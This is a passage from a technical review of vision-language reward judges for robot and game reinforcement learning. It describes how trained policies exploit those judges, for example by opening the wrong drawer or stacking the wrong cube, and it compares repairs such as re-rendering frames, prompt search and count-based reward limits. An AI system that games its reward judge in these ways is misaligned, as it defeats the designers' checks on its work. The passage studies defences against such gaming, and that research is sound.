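| Reward model | Contradictory scores, synonyms | Contradictory scores, change of perspective |
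|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 16.4% |
| RoboReward-8B | 3.4% | 11.4% |

Larger models were generally no more consistent than smaller ones in the same family, and written reasoning helped some models but not others. A consistent judge can also be inaccurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely contradicted itself when words were replaced with synonyms, but its scores were wrong by about one point out of five on average.

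A robot usually can't choose the wording of its instruction, so it can't exploit these contradictions directly. But the contradictions still make the reward depend on the designer's arbitrary choice, and in the Oracle task two similar prompts led to very different behaviour. Jeung and colleagues also had each model pick the best of 20 recorded attempts. Across 11 models, those with more contradictions tended to pick worse attempts, with a correlation of 0.88 between the contradiction rate and the progress lost.

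Picking from 20 finished recordings is a mild form of optimisation, but it can't create new attempts. A static benchmark contains failures by agents that never trained on the judge being tested. If a judge accepts almost every deceptive failure in the benchmark, that is a good reason to reject it. For a better judge, though, the benchmark can't show which errors a particular agent will reach or what behaviour those errors will replace. RoboReward-8B was among the most consistent and accurate models in the paraphrase test, yet a robot trained with it learned to pull the wrong drawer. The test had changed the wording of a single goal, so a model could pass without distinguishing between drawers.

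## Which changes reduce exploitation, and what do they cost?

If a check shows that a reward model rewards pulling the wrong drawer, the easiest response is to keep the reward and train against it less. In the drawer runs that started from the second initial policy, training less only slowed the exploitation. Luo and colleagues used those runs to compare Robometer with a combined reward, which multiplies Robometer's score by the output of a small classifier they had trained to recognise success. The table gives the average change from the initial policy over five runs with each reward, in percentage points.

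| Training completed | Robometer: success | Robometer: wrong-object failures | Combined reward: success | Combined reward: wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | +1.1 | +0.7 | +3.2 | −0.4 |
| Half | +3.1 | +2.0 | +8.6 | −0.7 |
| Three quarters | +6.2 | +2.7 | +12.6 | −1.5 |
| All | +8.4 | +3.8 | +15.5 | −0.6 |

Whenever success had risen in the Robometer runs, wrong-object failures had risen too. The early changes are small compared with the margin of error, which is about three points at the end of the runs, but they all go in the same direction. The combined reward raised success as much in half the training as Robometer did in a full run, without increasing wrong-object failures. Both rewards moved the policy a similar distance from its starting point, so the difference comes from the reward itself.

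The classifier gave the initial policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.05, below the overall mean of 0.12, so the reweighting rule predicts that they will become rarer. Under strong optimisation, in the selector run where Robometer alone had led to 54 wrong-object failures in 64 attempts, the combined reward led to 56 successes and no wrong-object failures.

However, this repair needs labels. Luo and colleagues trained the drawer classifier on 384 attempts that the simulator had marked as successes or failures, including attempts by policies that had already trained on a learned reward. That is far fewer than the 5,040 attempts in a training run, but the classifier covers only one task. The cube task needed 456 labels in one version and 2,536 in another. The classifier also did just as well without Robometer, raising success by 15.8 points over six runs, so the vision-language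 model added no measurable benefit once the designer had the labels.

### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues also found a repair that needs no labels. A wrong-object failure scores well because something has visibly moved, so they removed that movement from the frames:

1. During each attempt, store the simulator's state at each of the eight moments that Robometer will see.
2. In every stored state, return each object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position. Leave the robot and the named objects where they were.
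3. Render the eight frames again and have Robometer score them with the original instruction.

If the robot pulled the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer back where it started and the middle drawer still closed. On the initial policy's attempts, the new frames lowered Robometer's average score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. In the cube arrangement that Robometer had made worse, stacks of the wrong cube now averaged 0.01 and correct stacks averaged 0.55.

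The table shows how the trained policies performed. As a control, the researchers rendered the frames a second time without moving anything back.

| Task | Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes | None (initial policy) | 19% | 20% |
| Cubes | Re-rendered, decoy put back | 82% | 0% |
| Cubes | Re-rendered, nothing put back | 8% | 59% |
| Drawer | None (initial policy) | 17% | 14% |
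| Drawer | Robometer | 27% | 24% |
| Drawer | Ground truth | 32% | 16% |
| Drawer | Re-rendered, other drawers put back | 31% | 16% |
| Drawer | Re-rendered, nothing put back | 28% | 26% |

On the drawer task, the repaired reward matched the ground-truth reward to within about three points on both outcomes. The control still produced the exploit on both tasks, so the improvement came from putting the objects back. The benefit carried over to the physical arm, where the three repaired policies made wrong-object failures in 10.8% of 120 attempts, compared with 24.2% for the Robometer policies. The researchers tested the repaired policies after the others instead of interleaving the trials, so a change in the setup could account for some of the difference.

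Re-rendering requires a simulator that can restore an earlier state and move single objects. A designer with such a simulator could often compute a ground-truth reward instead, but would then have to write a success test for every task. Re-rendering needs only a list of the objects that each instruction names, which is easy to make for "open the middle drawer" but much harder for "tidy the desk".

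Re-rendering also hides side effects. If the robot knocks over a glass that the instruction doesn't mention, the new frames show the glass standing. This did no extra harm in the drawer runs. The share of attempts that pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, whether or not the robot succeeded, rose by 4.7 points, about the same as with the ground-truth reward. The method can only remove credit for moving the wrong object, so it would not have helped with the nut, where the judge was wrong about the object that the instruction named.

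Luo and colleagues tried a simpler rule with the same aim, setting the reward to zero whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, but it failed badly. A robot that opens the middle drawer nearly always nudges the drawers next to it, and 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes broke the rule. Training with the rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 attempts. Wrong-object failures also fell, from 72 to 29, because the robot now achieved very little overall. A looser limit might have worked better, but they report results only for 1 mm.

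### Changing the viewpoint

When a single camera hides depth, a second viewpoint can supply the missing information. Suppose the gripper is a distance $d$ too far away along the first camera's line of sight. That camera shows it in the right place. A second camera, whose line of sight crosses the first at an angle $\theta$, shows it displaced sideways by roughly

$$d \sin\theta$$

A 10 cm error produces a displacement of 10 cm at 90°, 5 cm at 30° and less than 1 cm at 5°, so the second camera has to be well away from the first.

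A second camera angle largely kept the Stanford students' simulated arm from stopping at the wrong depth, in the one task they tested. A designer could show the judge several views of each attempt or choose one at random. With random views, a gripper at the wrong depth would still fool the judge whenever the chosen camera didn't reveal the error, but its average reward would be lower than the reward for reaching the target, which looks right from every angle. The random choice works only if the agent can't tell which camera will score it. Otherwise it could learn a different way to fool the judge for each camera.

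On a physical robot, extra viewpoints mean extra cameras, and a poorly placed one could make the judge miss real successes.

The designer should also consider any text that accompanies the frames. *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) found that text from the robot's own software can sway a vision-language judge, so it is better to withhold such text when the frames should decide the verdict.

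### Rewriting the judge's instructions

On the nut task, an unadapted judge often reported success while the robot was still picking up the nut. Gumbsch and colleagues tried to correct such errors by changing only the wording of the judge's instructions. Their method, Demo2Reward, uses 3 to 10 expert demonstrations in which each moment carries a label for whether the task is complete. It works as follows:

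1. Cut each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at every later step. The labels give the correct verdict for each clip.
2. Show a second vision-language model the current instruction, its error rates, one labelled demonstration and five clips that the judge got wrong. Ask it for a better instruction.
3. Have the judge score all the clips with the new instruction, and keep it if it does better than the old one.
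4. Repeat this 100 times. Run ten such searches and choose the best instruction from all of them.

An instruction does better if it has a higher value of

$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR}$$

TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge correctly rejects, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it correctly accepts. With these weights, rejecting every finished clip lowers the score no more than accepting one extra unfinished clip in a hundred. An instruction that made the judge reject everything would score 1.00, and a perfect one only 1.01. A search can therefore get stuck on a useless instruction, so Gumbsch and colleagues run ten searches.

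The table compares the original instructions with the ones the method chose.

| Task | Unfinished clips rewarded | Finished clips rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Fit a square nut onto a square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the search used these same clips to choose the instructions, and the clips come from only three demonstrations per task.

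With the new instructions, the judge made fewer false positives but many more false negatives on the first two tasks. The gap in average reward between finished and unfinished clips shrank from 0.74 to 0.69 for the can and from 0.32 to 0.07 for the square nut, so the agents should have learned more slowly if the judge's errors were random. Yet agents trained with the new instructions did better on both tasks. This fits the earlier argument that false positives matter more when the agent can learn to produce them. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the judge may make different errors on an agent's attempts than on clips of experts.

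Gumbsch and colleagues then compared Demo2Reward with four other judges on four simulated tasks, including the nut and the stick:

- The same judge with its original instructions solved some tasks, but much less often.
- GVL, which shows a larger model a demonstration and asks what percentage of the task is complete, also solved some tasks.
- RoboCLIP, which measures how similar a video of the attempt is to a demonstration, trained no useful policies.
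- RoboReward trained no useful policies either, even when the researchers tried two other ways of scaling its scores. They suspect that a model trained on videos of real robots doesn't transfer well to these simulations.

Demo2Reward raised success rates by up to 40% and worked nearly as well as the ground-truth reward on the task of pushing a mug under a coffee machine. Even with the ground-truth reward, agents' success rates peaked at only about 60% to 80%. The new instructions also worked at least as well as the originals with a second training algorithm.

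On the physical robot that had to put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward did about as well as the ground-truth reward over three runs. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instructions. But the ground-truth reward was based on whether the gripper came within about 3 cm of a target, so it would also count an attempt in which the lid had slipped. The rewritten instruction was stricter and required the judge to look at the lid and reject any attempt in which the gripper still held it.

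A designer can read the new instructions before training, which is an advantage over a retrained reward model, but some of them are strange. The one for pulling the box describes a blue stick as red, apparently because the judge interprets the image that way. Two of the three instructions for closing a box with its cover require the box to be lifted off the table, and one of those never mentions the cover. Gumbsch and colleagues report that all three led to similar success rates, so the judge may have mistaken the cover for the box. Several instructions also rely on a green dot or ball in the picture, presumably a marker that the simulator draws at the goal. Instructions like these could fail if the scene looks different, and the researchers acknowledge that the method may overfit to the demonstrations.

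The method adds no computation while the agent trains, but the search beforehand can require many verdicts from the judge. Three demonstrations of up to 100 steps give up to 300 clips, so testing 1,000 candidate instructions on all of them would take up to 300,000 verdicts. The computation per verdict is limited because the model is small and each verdict is a single character.

The clips also never show an expert opening the wrong drawer. They show unfinished attempts at the right task, so the search has no examples of a completed action on another object, which should fail. Rewording might not help Robometer anyway, because the model doesn't connect the word "middle" with a particular drawer.

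That weakness also explains why subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" failed to fix the problem. Naming the top drawer raises the scores of real successes, so the subtraction penalises them. Successes outscored wrong-object failures in only 19% of comparisons, much worse than guessing.

### Limiting what an exploit can earn

The designer can also change how the judge's scores become rewards without changing the judge. Klissarov and colleagues did this in Motif by dropping scores below the median and discounting repeated messages. Dropping low scores doesn't remove exploits, because an exploit by definition gets a high score.

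The discount divides a message's reward by its count raised to a power $\beta$, which is 3 in Motif. How well this limits repetition depends on $\beta$. If a message first earns 1, then $n$ appearances earn

$$1 + \frac{1}{2^\beta} + \frac{1}{3^\beta} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0$ there is no discount, and a thousand appearances earn 1,000. With $\beta = 1$ they earn about 7.5, but the total still grows without limit as the agent continues. The total is bounded only when $\beta$ is above 1, at about 1.64 for $\beta = 2$ and 1.20 for $\beta = 3$. In the experiments, agents got stuck in endless loops when the count was removed, but otherwise the exponent had little effect on the game score.

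A ceiling reduces the gain from an exploit but doesn't eliminate it, because the first appearance still earns the full reward and the count restarts with each new game. Suppose a worthless message earns 1 and takes ten steps to trigger. An agent does best to trigger it once in every game unless it can earn more than 1 in ten steps elsewhere.

The ceiling has no effect on an exploit that is rewarded only once. In the main drawer experiment, Robometer gave a single reward at the end of each attempt, so there were no repeated rewards to discount. The false Oracle also ended the game the first time it appeared, and the reward for this came from the environment. Motif's discount doesn't apply to environment rewards.

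Discounting also reduces rewards for useful behaviour that repeats. The tenth time a game displays "The door opens.", the reward has fallen to a thousandth of its original value, even if the door leads somewhere new.

ELLM's limit is stricter and allows a reward for each goal at most once per game. Du and colleagues report that this limit is essential to the method, because without it the agent can keep pursuing the same goal. The limit can also make a matching error more harmful. If chopping a tree earns the reward for chopping grass, and the system counts that goal as achieved, the agent can no longer earn anything by chopping grass in that game.

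Huang and colleagues combined a one-time reward with a penalty for frequency in a method called BiMI, short for binary mutual information. Let $s(\tau, l)$ be the judge's similarity score between the agent's recent behaviour $\tau$ and an instruction $l$. The reward is

$$r(\tau, l) = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[s(\tau, l) \ge q] - f(l),\ 0\big)$$

The bracket is 1 if the score reaches the threshold $q$ and 0 otherwise, and the agent can earn this reward only once per instruction. The researchers set $q$ so that a chosen share of examples of correctly followed instructions pass. The term $f(l)$ is the fraction of time steps at which the judge marked the instruction as fulfilled, measured on the previous version of the policy. If the judge marked "climb the ladder" as fulfilled at 2% of steps, a match earns 0.98. At 60% of steps, a match earns 0.4.

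The penalty therefore grows as an exploit becomes more common. But an exploit with a frequency of 60% still earns something, and a rare one earns almost the full reward. The penalty is also the same whether the judge wrongly considers an instruction fulfilled or the agent has learned to fulfil it reliably.

The table shows scores for Pixl2R, which uses only the current frame and is one of the CLIP-based judges that Huang and colleagues tested. Higher scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

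| Rewards added to the game's own | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, one-time reward only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Compared with the unmodified judge, BiMI raised the score by 14% in *Montezuma's Revenge* and by 199% in Minigrid, but lowered it by 15% in Crafter. The one-time reward had helped in Crafter, so the frequency penalty caused the loss there. Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to characteristics of the task, and they exclude Crafter when they credit the penalty with a further 23% improvement. With their second judge, the score again rose in *Montezuma's Revenge* (4%) and Minigrid (74%) and fell in Crafter (12%).

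In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the repaired rewards were concentrated at important places, and agents received very little for falling off cliffs. This seems to have allowed the exploration bonus to work. Adding the bonus to BiMI brought the score to 0.267, while adding it to the unmodified judge had brought it to only 0.176, barely above the bonus alone.

The gains look smaller when compared with agents that had no judge. In Minigrid, about half of the 199% gain only offset harm the judge had done, and with the exploration bonus, the repaired judge added only 4%. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it added 53%. In Crafter, agents with the repaired judge and the bonus scored 44% below agents with the bonus alone, and also below agents that received only the game's own reward.
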